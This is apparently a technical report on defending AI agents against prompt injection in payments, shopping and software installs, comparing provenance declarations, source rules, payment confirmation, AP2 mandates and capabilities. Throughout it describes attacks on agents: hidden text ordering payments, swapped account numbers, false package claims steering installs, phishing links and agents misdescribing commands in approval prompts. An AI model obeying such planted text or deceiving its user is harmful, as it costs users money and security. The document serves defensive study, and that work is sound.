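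Some sites already block AI agents deliberately. According to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch report, Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from its shop. Other sites block agents by accident because their checks for human visitors can't distinguish a customer's agent from an abusive bot; the IETF slides describe these agents as "guilty by association". A signature could help an honest agent get past those checks, but it would also make the agent easier for Amazon to block.

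Web developers had a similar argument in 2017 over a header to mark automated browsers. Shekyan (2017), in *Proposal to advertise UA automation*, suggested that websites could use it to leave out advertisements or direct the program to an API. The replies raised several objections:

- If the header removed advertisements, ordinary users would add it to their own requests.
- People who wanted to hide their automation would build a browser that didn't send it.
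- Mark Nottingham doubted that many automated browsers would use it, since they usually want the same page that a person gets.
- Websites already used the browser's name to shut out certain browsers, and the header would give them another way to do this.

Shekyan answered that websites should treat the header as one clue among several. He also wanted browsers to send it only when opening a page, so that other companies with images or scripts on the page wouldn't learn of the automation. The discussion ended within a week, after one critic complained that nobody had given a convincing use for the header.

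A provenance declaration has a clearer use, but honest hosts would face the same disincentive. Browsers send fetch metadata for all their users, so no customer gets a worse price for having it. If declaring its sources gets Ana's agent blocked or overcharged, her host will do better by leaving the declaration out. As Loosemore points out, an agent that uses the customer's own browser may look just like the customer. The bank can refuse to trust API calls that lack a declaration, but on its website it often can't tell that one is missing.

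The host could limit the damage by sending declarations only where a service needs them. Web Bot Auth already lets a server refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, including one over particular headers. A bank could ask for a declaration in the same way, but only for payments and changes to account settings. A shop would not need one while Ana's agent was comparing prices. It could still ask for one at checkout and raise the price then, but the agent would already have the advertised price and could show Ana the difference.

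## Does knowing the source show whether the user wants the action?

Even if Ana's agent host traces every value correctly, leaves out no source and has earned her bank's trust, the bank can't tell whether she wants a payment just by knowing where the order came from. The same true declaration can accompany both wanted and unwanted payments.

### Four payments with one declaration

In each case below, Ana's agent reads one email that really comes from her plumber's address, then orders a $240 payment to an account number given in the email. She has never paid him before.

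| Payment | What Ana asked | What the email contains | Does she want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | "Pay the invoice my plumber emailed me" | His invoice | Yes |
| Changed account number | The same | His invoice with a thief's account number, sent by someone who has broken into his mailbox | No |
| Instruction to follow | "Do what my plumber's email asks" | A request to pay a deposit on a new boiler | Yes |
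| Planted order | "When is my plumber coming?" | A date, and hidden text telling any assistant to pay a deposit | No |

The host would send the same declaration each time:

```
Agent-Provenance: amount=mail:plumber.example,
                  account=mail:plumber.example,
                  context=(user mail:plumber.example)
```

Under the illustrative policy, the bank would ask Ana about all four payments, and it would have the same information to show her each time.

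The invoice and the changed account number differ in who owns the account. The host can't declare the owner because it has no information about that either, though the bank may have a clue if other customers have reported the account. The instruction and the planted order differ in what Ana asked for, but the declaration contains only the word `user`. Sending her request would distinguish those two payments, but it wouldn't show whether an account belongs to a thief.

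Ahn and Lee (2026), in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, a study of agents on Android phones, write the two conditions separately:

```
Allow(action) = SourceEligible(action) AND TaskAuthorized(action)
```

An agent may take text from an approved website and send it to someone the user never approved, or send the right person an attachment from the wrong site. A provenance declaration is evidence about the source, but not about whether the user approved the recipient.

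*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests how much it helps to know what the user authorised as well as where a value came from. It uses 50 test cases in which the wrong value comes from trusted material and nobody has planted an instruction. In one, a user wants to send a summary to her manager, and the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. Outdated directories and old email threads can cause the same mistake. A check on sources alone let all 50 wrong calls through. The paper's full system, which also compares each value with a list of what the user authorised, blocked all 50 and carried out all 50 harmless counterparts. However, the system was given the correct list for every task, so the test shows how useful an accurate list is, but not how well a host could produce one. A stricter check, which accepted only values written in the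 user's request, also blocked every wrong call but refused 16 of the 50 harmless tasks, because those users had written things like "my manager" instead of an address.

The wording around a value is another clue. In an example from *Agent-Sentry*, a user asks her agent to pay the bill in a file, but an attacker has added "use this account instead" at the end. The paper's reviewing model allows a value that comes from descriptive text and blocks one that comes from a passage giving orders. Applied strictly to Ana's payments, this rule would allow the invoice and block the planted order. But it would also block the deposit she told her agent to pay, and it would allow the thief's account number if he had simply typed it into the invoice.

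### Right and wrong choices from the same list

Users often describe what they want without naming it. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to delete her largest file. The agent lists the files and picks an identifier. Every identifier it could pick, right or wrong, comes from that list, so the source doesn't show whether it picked the right one. A declaration sent to her storage service would name the service's own listing as the source, whether the agent had chosen the largest file or planted text had steered it to her tax records.

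FORGE, their monitor, handles this case by repeating the selection. It takes the criterion "largest" from the user's request, finds the largest file in the listing and requires the agent's choice to match. That rule left two gaps. After the agent deletes the largest file, a new listing has a new largest file, which the rule would let it delete too. And if the agent runs a search that returns only one file, that file is automatically the largest. Palumbo and colleagues added a second rule, which refuses the deletion if a different file is the largest in any listing the agent has read.

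Most choices involve more than one criterion. In a few test runs, a user asked for the highest-rated hotel within a price limit, while planted text told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. FORGE allowed the booking because the hotel was in the trusted catalogue, the dates were the user's own, and the selection rule didn't cover price limits or ratings. A full declaration of the call's sources wouldn't have given the booking service a reason to reject it either.

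### The cost of refusing outside content

If a service can't tell from a call's source whether the user wants it, it could refuse every call that follows outside content, much as a bank refuses cross-site transfers. The table compares the two policies using only assumed numbers.

| | Agents' calls to a service | Transfers through a bank's web form |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
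| Requests with an outside source | 6,000 | 5 |
| Hijacked or forged requests among them | 3 | 3 |
| Wanted requests that the service refuses | 5,997 | 2 |

Both policies stop three attacks, but the bank also turns away two legitimate customers, while the other service refuses 5,997 calls that users wanted. If the service asked users to confirm these calls instead of refusing them, it would ask about 2,000 times for each hijacked call. Even with 300 hijacked calls a day instead of three, users would have wanted 95% of the refused calls. The service refuses so many more legitimate requests than the bank because people use agents to read things and act on them, while bank transfers almost never start on another site's page.

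Benchmarks give a rough idea of whether 6,000 is too high. Ahn and Lee examined sensitive arguments, such as payees, recipients and amounts, in the correct solutions to AgentDojo's tasks. Of 81 such arguments, 44 appeared in the agent's environment but not in the user's request. A narrower definition of "sensitive" gives 25 of 57. They only compared text, so this doesn't prove where an agent would get each value. Ma and colleagues sorted the 60 tasks in AgentDyn by how much the user leaves open. In 22 tasks, the request names the action and every value. In 30, the agent has to find a value somewhere else, and in the other eight it has to find out what to do, as when a user tells it to follow the instructions in John's email. AgentDyn's tasks were meant to be open-ended, so ordinary users may delegate less than this.

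Coarse rules also block calls the user wants. Ahn and Lee built a monitor that withheld any state-changing call if the agent had recently read content from an untrusted app. It blocked all 19 attacks that two models attempted, but also all 20 harmless messages sent after the agent had read the same content. In another trial, it flagged an unrelated task because its record of what the agent had read lasted for 60 seconds. The strict policy tested with FORGE had the same weakness and more than halved task completion.

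Blocking only the instructions in outside text doesn't avoid the problem. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that planted instructions are rare and that most third-party instructions are helpful, such as "Please log in first" on a checkout page. They put at least one helpful instruction in every task. Two filters trained to detect planted instructions, ProtectAI and PIGuard, couldn't tell them from helpful ones, and agents using these filters completed almost no tasks.

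A more precise measure of influence has a similar flaw. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) studies a signal that estimates how strongly each source affected a call. Moving a required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result made the call look more like an attack, although the user's permission and the intended effect stayed the same. Unauthorised calls still scored higher overall, so the signal is somewhat informative, but the paper concludes that it shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether to authorise a call.

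### Several authors on one page

The plumber's email had one sender, but a web page often has many authors, and its origin identifies none of them. This is a problem for Victor Huang's idea, from the W3C session, of letting sites refuse information from reddit.com, where strangers write nearly everything. If a boiler manufacturer's support account posts a repair guide there and a scammer replies with a fake payment link, the host would declare reddit.com as the source of both.

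Sec-Fetch-Site is just as coarse, but coarseness matters more for an agent that reads pages across the web than for a bank checking requests from its own pages. Li and colleagues note that the same instruction is more reliable in the official parts of a page than in its user reviews. According to *PIPES*, a browser tool may combine the article, advertisements, menus and comments into a single run of text, removing the boundaries between them before the model reads it. Leaving out the least trustworthy parts isn't always right. One participant in the W3C session, kbabbitt, said that an agent planning a trip should perhaps notice an advertisement for a discounted flight but ignore one that claims the computer has a virus.

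Private records can have several authors too. Ma and colleagues give the example of an order history, which contains order numbers from the shop's system alongside product names and descriptions that sellers wrote. Labeling the whole record as coming from the shop would be accurate, but it would make a seller's text look like the shop's.

On Android, the agent may not receive the origin. Many phone agents read the screen through the accessibility interface, which was designed for tools such as screen readers. Ahn and Lee opened a test page that contained a frame from a second origin. The browser had both origins, but the accessibility data they inspected named only the app displaying the page. A host that relies on this interface has no document origins to declare. When the researchers modified a browser to supply the origins, a policy could allow content from one frame and refuse it from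 the other. Origins still can't distinguish a comment from the text around it, because both are part of the same document.

Some platforms could label each item separately. *PIPES* divides a tool's output into units with one author each, such as an email, a review or a bug report, and checks whether each unit contains the kind of information the agent was looking for. If the agent opened the inbox to get a verification code from GitHub, *PIPES* accepts GitHub's message and removes a message in which an unrelated sender tries to redirect the agent. With labels for each item, a host could name a comment's author in its declaration, but the website would have to publish authorship in machine-readable form. Ordinary web pages and files usually don't include this.

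ROPE blocked the electricity bill payment because, without such labels, it couldn't distinguish the company's account number from one an attacker might have planted. In seven other cases, the user had left a sensitive value to be filled in entirely from content an attacker could write, and the attack succeeded. Ma and colleagues explain that the real and planted values had the same origin, so no check on origins could have separated them.

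### Persuasion without instructions

An attacker can influence an agent's choice without giving it orders. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to add a software package to a project and finds two candidates, connreef and poolwarden. Connreef has a release 14 months newer than poolwarden's and 69 times as many weekly downloads. Poolwarden's publisher falsely states in its package description that connreef is frozen and that poolwarden is the maintained successor. The agent installs poolwarden, even though the description contains no instruction or hidden text and the publisher is using its own account.

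A sentence of this kind decided the choice in all 90 trials with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and in 66 of 90 with gpt-oss:120b. Without it, neither model ever made the wrong choice. When the agent had to call an installation tool, Claude Opus 5 passed it the attacker's package in 43 of 72 trials, and GPT-5.5 never did. Louck and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size or release date, though newer models may do better.

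A declaration would truthfully give the package registry, or poolwarden's entry in it, as the source of the package name, but it would look the same if poolwarden really were the better choice. Telling the model who made a claim doesn't help much either. When Louck and colleagues presented each description as a statement by its publisher, the attack still worked in 72 of 72 trials, with the agent repeating the attribution and then relying on the claim. An accurate source label can even make a false claim more convincing. When they attached a valid digital signature to the attacker's package, the attack worked in 69 of 72 trials, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

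Ordinary marketing can also influence what a shopping agent buys. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) compares "best-seller" claims and endorsements to a hidden discount, because they make the agent more likely to choose a product, as a lower price would. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position affected the choice even when the agent received the products as data instead of viewing a web page. A declaration of where the purchase call's arguments came from wouldn't record the product's position, because position isn't one of those arguments.

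Participants in the W3C session disagreed about how much this matters. One, posting as mt_hates_irc, argued that a price limit doesn't stop a site from steering an agent to a slightly overpriced product, and that a trick that works on one copy of an agent will work on all of them. Another, aaj, considered this a different and less frightening problem, since overpaying for a sweater is less bad than letting a merchant read one's email. That view is reasonable when the harm is a small overpayment, but in the poolwarden case the same kind of persuasion puts an attacker's software in the user's project.

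### Services where source rules still help

The calculation above treats all of a service's calls alike, but a service can set a separate rule for each kind of call. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 daily calls change a password, a payment limit or a recovery address. Two of these come after the agent has read outside content, and one of those two is hijacked. Refusing both stops the hijacked call and blocks one wanted call, which is about as good as the browser rule. Almost any service could protect its account settings this way, and a code-hosting site could also protect project deletion. Ana might have to start a new session to change her password after her agent has read her mail, which is a small inconvenience. If a password reset needs a code sent by email, the service can make an exception for its own messages.

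Payments and messages need outside information more often, but the people involved usually have addresses that a platform can authenticate. The host or the service can then require a payee's account number to come from a sender the user named, as ROPE does. On the AgentDyn tasks that leave a value for the agent to find, agents protected by ROPE completed 44.2%, and 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Among the other defences with low attack success rates, the best completed 24.2%. This kind of rule suits banks, mail providers, calendars and messaging services. It doesn't stop a thief who uses the plumber's real mailbox, and it can't check the content of a message. In one test, a user asked the agent to send her colleague Alice a summary of an article. Text in the article got the agent to send Alice a phishing link as well, and ROPE allowed it because Alice was the right recipient. Harmful content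 reached an approved destination in 21 of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE.

A coarse rule can also be justified if the service gets few agent calls and a wrong one would be very harmful. A company's treasury system, for example, could refuse every payment influenced by outside content and have staff enter the legitimate ones by hand. At the W3C session, aaj proposed a fixed "outer envelope" that limits which sites an agent can act on and where it can paste data. This would remove a large part of the attack surface and leave the rest to other defences. A consumer bank or a shop would lose too many wanted calls if it refused everything that followed outside content, so it would need a looser envelope.

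| Kind of call | Useful source rule | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to account settings | Refuse outside sources | Little, apart from some wanted changes that it blocks |
| Payments and messages | Require a sender the user named | Stolen mailboxes and harmful message text |
| Deleting files or projects | Require the user to name the target | Requests such as "delete the largest file", which it blocks |
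| Shopping, travel and software packages | None that is both safe and usable | Persuasion and false claims |

Source rules help least with shops and package registries because the user hasn't chosen the item yet. A rule that requires the user to name the package prevents the agent from doing the task, while one that accepts any name from the catalogue also accepts the attacker's package.

Louck and colleagues suggest a different check for catalogues, which lets publishers make claims about their own products but not about a rival's. The check compares who wrote a sentence with whose product it describes, so nobody has to find out whether the claim is true. It flagged only 6 of 645 pairs of real listings. When the researchers used it to decide which descriptions to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices. The catalogue or the agent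 host would have to run the check before the agent chooses, because by the time a service receives the order, the false sentence has already influenced the choice. The check also can't stop sellers from exaggerating the merits of their own products.

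## What proof of the user's approval could a service require?

If a declaration can't show whether Ana wants a payment, her bank can ask her. Websites already use two kinds of evidence against forged requests. Sec-Fetch-Site describes where a request came from, and a CSRF token shows that it came from a page the site gave to that user. Ana's agent can pass both checks because it can read every page and press every button that she can, so the bank needs proof that the agent can't produce by itself.

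A signature on Ana's original request would let a service catch some operations she didn't ask for, but not a payment to the wrong account. In the SC Media commentary *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale suggests that the agent host hash the user's request together with the operation it calls for, sign the result and attach it to every tool call. If Ana asked for a summary of a PDF and her agent tried to change an email address, the service would find the mismatch and refuse. But if she asked it to "pay the invoice", a payment to the plumber and a payment to the stranger would both match. The signature can't cover the account number because Ana never gave one. Kale also recommends that the agent only draft important changes and that a separate step check each draft before carrying it out. For Ana's payment, that step could include asking her to approve the details the agent has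 found.

### Approval of one exact payment

The approval must apply to only one payment. The bank states the payee and the amount, Ana approves them through a channel that her agent can't operate, and a signature covers those details so that nobody can reuse the approval for another payment. European payment rules already require "dynamic linking", which ties a customer's approval to a specific amount and payee. StandICT.eu, a European project on technical standards, notes that payment providers can meet this requirement with Secure Payment Confirmation, a browser feature.

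W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) defines the feature, which uses passkeys. A passkey is a private key that a device will use only after its owner provides a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. In a purchase from an online shop, it works like this:

1. The customer chooses to pay, and the shop contacts her bank.
2. The bank sends the shop a random number, called a challenge, and the identifiers of her passkeys.
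3. The shop passes these to the browser with the payee, the amount and the name of her card.
4. The browser displays the details in its own window, which scripts on the shop's page can't bypass.
5. If she agrees, her device signs the details and the challenge.
6. The shop forwards the signed data to the bank, which checks the signature and compares every detail with what it expected.

The comparison in step 6 is necessary because the shop supplies the details. A dishonest shop could tell the bank that a purchase costs $100 and have the browser display $1. The signed data would then contain $1, so the bank would refuse the payment.

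The current draft, dated 2 July 2026, can't advance to the next stage until two independent browser implementations work together. W3C announced in 2023 that Chrome was already shipping the feature.

### Secure Payment Confirmation for Ana's payment

A bank could adapt the procedure to orders from agents:

1. Ana's agent orders a $240 payment to the account number in the stranger's email.
2. The bank holds the order, looks up who owns the account and creates a challenge for this order alone.
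3. It sends a notification to Ana's phone, which opens a page on the bank's own site. The page asks the browser to confirm the payment.
4. The browser displays the account holder's name and the amount. Ana doesn't recognise the name and refuses.

If she had approved, the signed data would have included:

```
challenge    (a random number for this order)
payeeName    "R. Marsh, account ending 9902"
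total        240.00 USD
instrument   "Current account ending 1188"
```

Secure Payment Confirmation has fields for the payee's name and web address but not for an account number, which is the only thing the stranger changed. If the bank copied the name from the agent's order, the window might show the plumber's name, and Ana would approve a payment to the stranger. The bank should instead fill the name field with the name registered to the account and the last digits of the account number.

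The user's answer gives the service information that the declaration could not. In the earlier example of four payments with the same declaration, Ana would recognise that she had asked her agent to pay the invoice and the boiler deposit, but not the planted order. She might still approve the payment to the thief's account if she believed that her plumber had changed banks. Her signature proves that she agreed to the details, but someone may have deceived her about them.

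### Can the agent click "yes"?

WebMCP's `requestUserInteraction()` function lets a web page's tool pause to ask the user something. Chrome for Developers mentions an ongoing discussion about managing consent between the parties, but its guidance doesn't explain how the tool would know that a person had answered. If the user answers by clicking an ordinary button on the page, an agent that can click buttons can click it too. A bank could use the function to pause its transfer tool, then start Secure Payment Confirmation to get an answer it can verify.

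Secure Payment Confirmation requires a fingerprint, face scan or PIN for the passkey as well as a click. But the draft includes a test mode, `autoAccept`, in which the browser skips the window showing the payment details and continues as if the user had read and accepted them. Browsers should first check that they are running under automation, but some agents control the browser with automation tools. Ana would still have to give her fingerprint, but she might do so without having seen the payee, and the signed data would be the same as if she had.

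Asking for approval on a separate device avoids most of this. If the agent runs on Ana's laptop and the bank sends the question to her phone, the agent has nothing to click. She loses this protection if she also lets an agent operate the phone, as the Android agents that Ahn and Lee studied do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner want browsers to use a secure interface to reserve certain sensitive actions for real users.

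### Do people read the question?

Roesner and Kohlbrenner also warn against relying on users to pay attention. They cite research from 2007 to 2010 showing that people often miss or ignore warnings and that frequent prompts make them less careful. In one of those studies, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent simulated phishing messages to 60 people, and 97% fell for at least one. When the browser interrupted them with a warning, 79% heeded it, but only one person heeded a warning that didn't interrupt. These results are old and concern fake websites, not agents. They suggest that an interruption can work, but they don't show how well it works after many repetitions.

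Frequent approval requests are a serious problem for agents. In the earlier calculation with assumed numbers, a service that requested approval for every call with an outside source would do so roughly 2,000 times for each hijacked call. A user who has already approved 1,999 requests has little reason to read the next one closely.

The bank should also write the approval question from its own records and leave out the agent's explanation. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked asked for permission, but they described the attacker's command as the maintainer's fix. If Ana's agent writes the question, it may similarly tell her that the stranger's account belongs to the plumber.

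The W3C draft also lets browsers allow a page to open the confirmation window when the user hasn't clicked anything. It warns that this could lead to spam and to clickjacking, in which a page tricks the user into clicking a button by making it appear where they were about to click. It suggests that browsers ignore clicks for a moment after the window opens and require a user action before showing it again. The page must also be visible, so an agent can't open the window from a background tab.

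### Approval before the user leaves

Ana can't approve each payment if she wants her agent to work while she sleeps. Google gives the example of an agent buying tickets as soon as they go on sale. The user has to approve limits for such a purchase in advance.

OAuth, the standard that many services use to issue access tokens, has an extension for detailed permissions. An ordinary OAuth permission can be as broad as "payments". With Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as a standard in 2023, the agent host can ask for something much narrower:

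```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "240.00" },
  "creditorName": "Plumber",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(the plumber's account)" }
}
```

The bank shows Ana these details and, if she agrees, issues a token valid only for this payment. If planted text later gives the agent another account number, the bank refuses the order because it doesn't match the token. The standard defines the format, but each industry or service defines its own permission types, so a host may need different code for different banks. The method works best when the host knows the payee before Ana leaves. She also has to approve the request somewhere the agent can't approve it for her.

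The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, can cover purchases whose details the agent finds later. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. An open mandate contains limits, while a closed one applies to a single finished purchase. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase in the user's absence works as follows:

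1. The shopping agent drafts open mandates with limits on the purchase and the payment.
2. A program called the Trusted Surface shows them to the user and obtains her approval. This program must not use a language model. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent chooses products, and the shop signs the contents and price of the order.
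4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order and sends them with the open ones.
5. The shop and the payment provider check the signatures, and ordinary code compares the order with every limit.

If the user is present, she approves the closed mandates herself, much as in Secure Payment Confirmation.

AP2 is still under development. In version 0.2, released in April 2026, Google added support for purchases made in the user's absence. It also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The AP2 project says two FIDO working groups will continue the standardisation, and the alliance has announced that its work on agents has begun. Mastercard contributed a companion format called Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way to define and communicate a user's consent, and Verifiable Intent as the way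 to prove it later to a bank, card network or shop. EMVCo, which maintains technical specifications for payment cards, has published a separate draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that it would let the companies involved in a card payment see information about what the customer authorised.

For *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) built their own system to test AP2 because they found no complete public deployment.

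### What a hijacked agent can do within the limits

AP2's security document assumes that attackers will hijack some agents. It calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on limits to contain the damage. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on payees, amounts, total budget, frequency, dates and payment methods.

Suppose Ana's plumber services several buildings for her and accepts payments through AP2. She signs an open mandate that names him as the only payee and allows up to $300 once a month, with a total budget of $1,200. Here is what would happen if planted text hijacked her agent:

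| The agent's attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay the stranger | Refused, because he isn't an allowed payee |
| Pay the plumber twice in one month | Refused, because of the frequency limit |
| Pay the plumber $300 for a $90 job | Accepted |
| Pay the plumber $300 a month for four months for no work | Accepted, until the budget runs out |

Ana can lose at most $1,200, all of it to someone she knows and could ask for a refund. Without the payee limit, the stranger could take the whole budget. AP2's standard limits can't express conditions such as "only if the boiler is fixed", so a false email could still trigger a payment she had approved for the repair.

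A hijacked agent has more freedom when shopping, because the user leaves the choice of product open. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) added false statements to product descriptions about what was in stock or which product had replaced another. In 73.3% of trials, an agent using one of Google's small Flash-Lite models then chose a more expensive product than the one it should have bought. Every signature was valid and the cart matched the shop's listing. Another attack used hidden instructions and succeeded 56% of the time, producing a validly signed cart that didn't match what the shop had shown the user. The false statements worked on all 17 Google models tested but succeeded only 1.2% of the time against a model from another company, so better training may help.

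Louck and colleagues' defence, A-VIP, compares the cart with the listing. This check blocked the mismatched carts without refusing any legitimate ones. It can't detect the more expensive product, because that product is in the listing. A-VIP therefore asks the user to confirm any spending her signed request didn't authorise. It wouldn't need to ask about a purchase within a budget she had stated.

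AP2's code includes two sample shopping agents. The one for absent users sets a list of payees and a price range, but the one for users who are present sets no limits and leaves the user to check the finished cart. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports that the specification itself leaves payee limits unenforced. The published text does instruct payment providers to check every limit in a mandate, but it doesn't require a mandate to include a payee limit. It also uses units inconsistently, defining price ranges in whole cents but giving a maximum of 100.50 in the example beneath the definition.

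An attacker can also interfere before the user signs, because the shopping agent drafts the limits. If Ana's agent has already read the stranger's email, it might add him to the list of payees or ask for twelve payments instead of one. The Trusted Surface would display the draft accurately, but Ana would have to notice the problem. Aviv and colleagues conclude that if someone has manipulated the agent beforehand, valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent.

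### Capabilities

Hardy preferred to solve the confused deputy problem with capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and grant the right to use it. In his compiler story, the customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging output file. The customer would have no capability for the billing file, so he couldn't make the compiler overwrite it. The compiler would keep its own capability for the statistics file and use it only for statistics.

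Ana's agent works more like the original compiler. Her token allows payments to anyone, and an account number is just text that a stranger can supply as easily as she can. With capabilities, the bank would replace the general token with a reference such as "pay the plumber's account, up to $300, once". The agent could still read the stranger's account number but couldn't pay it.

One attack on AP2 closely resembles the compiler's mistake. The shopping agent finds a user's payment methods by sending an email address to her digital wallet. Louck and colleagues planted an instruction to look up another user's address, and it worked 90% of the time. A-VIP replaces the address with a single-use token for the current session, so the agent can't name anyone else. Louck and colleagues say this defence treats the user's signed intent as a "capability grant". An AP2 open mandate that names a payee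 also resembles a capability, because the same signed object contains both the permission and the payee it applies to.

| | Provenance declaration | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank receives | A statement about the agent's sources | A reference that the bank issued |
| What it has to trust | The agent host | Its own records |
| Payment to the stranger | It can ask Ana, and name the source | The agent has no reference for his account |
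| First payment to the plumber | It asks the same kind of question | Someone has to create the reference first |
| Unwanted second payment to the plumber | It may learn who influenced the agent | It accepts the payment if the limits allow it |
| What it learns about Ana's mail | Some or all of the senders | Nothing |

The first payment is difficult for capabilities because someone has to decide which account belongs to the plumber. If the agent takes the account number from an email, the original problem returns. The bank could create the reference after Ana approves the new payee on her phone, so that one careful approval covers many later payments.

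*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) uses another method, in which a permission can refer to something the agent hasn't found yet. In the paper's example, an agent has to send a report to Alice once. The permission covers only the address the company directory gives for her, so an address in a planted message doesn't qualify. An application can also require approval of the exact call. If the agent then edits the report, or even produces an identical copy, the approval no longer applies. A failed attempt still uses up the permission, which prevents duplicate messages but means the agent can't retry after a fault. If the directory entry is wrong, the report would go to the wrong person.

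Limited permissions can interact in unexpected ways. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent that may delete file B once and file A once. The system checks the permissions in that order. If someone extends the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, so the agent can no longer delete B but can delete A a second time.

Hardy's compiler also had an advantage over a model because its fixed code always used each capability for the same purpose. A model has all its capabilities in one context, and planted text can cause it to use the wrong one. If Ana gives her agent references for her plumber, her landlord and her savings account, the stranger may not be able to take her money, but he can still get the agent to pay the landlord twice. The host can reduce this risk by giving the agent only the references it needs for the current task.

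### Using a declaration to decide when to ask

Approvals and capabilities don't need a provenance declaration, but a declaration can make approval questions rarer and more useful. Suppose the bank always asks Ana about a new payee, whatever the declaration contains. For saved payees, it asks only if the amount is unusual and the agent has read outside content, or if the declaration is missing. A dishonest host could avoid questions about saved payees by declaring everything as `user`, but it still couldn't pay a new payee without Ana's approval. This is safer than the earlier three-outcome policy, which accepted a payment to a new payee within her limit if the host declared `account=user`.

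The bank can also name the declared sources in its question. The account holder's name might mean nothing to Ana if her plumber trades under a company name, but seeing two different senders for one invoice would give her a reason to phone him. The bank should say that the host declared these sources, because the bank can't verify them.

When Ana is away, the bank can use the declaration to decide which payments to hold. In the boiler example, she approved the amount and the account in advance, and a false email triggered the payment. If the declaration lists an unfamiliar sender, the bank could hold the money until she answers in the morning. It would hold some genuine payments too, because her agent often reads other mail before the plumber's, but a delay of a few hours usually harms her less than paying for a boiler that still doesn't work.
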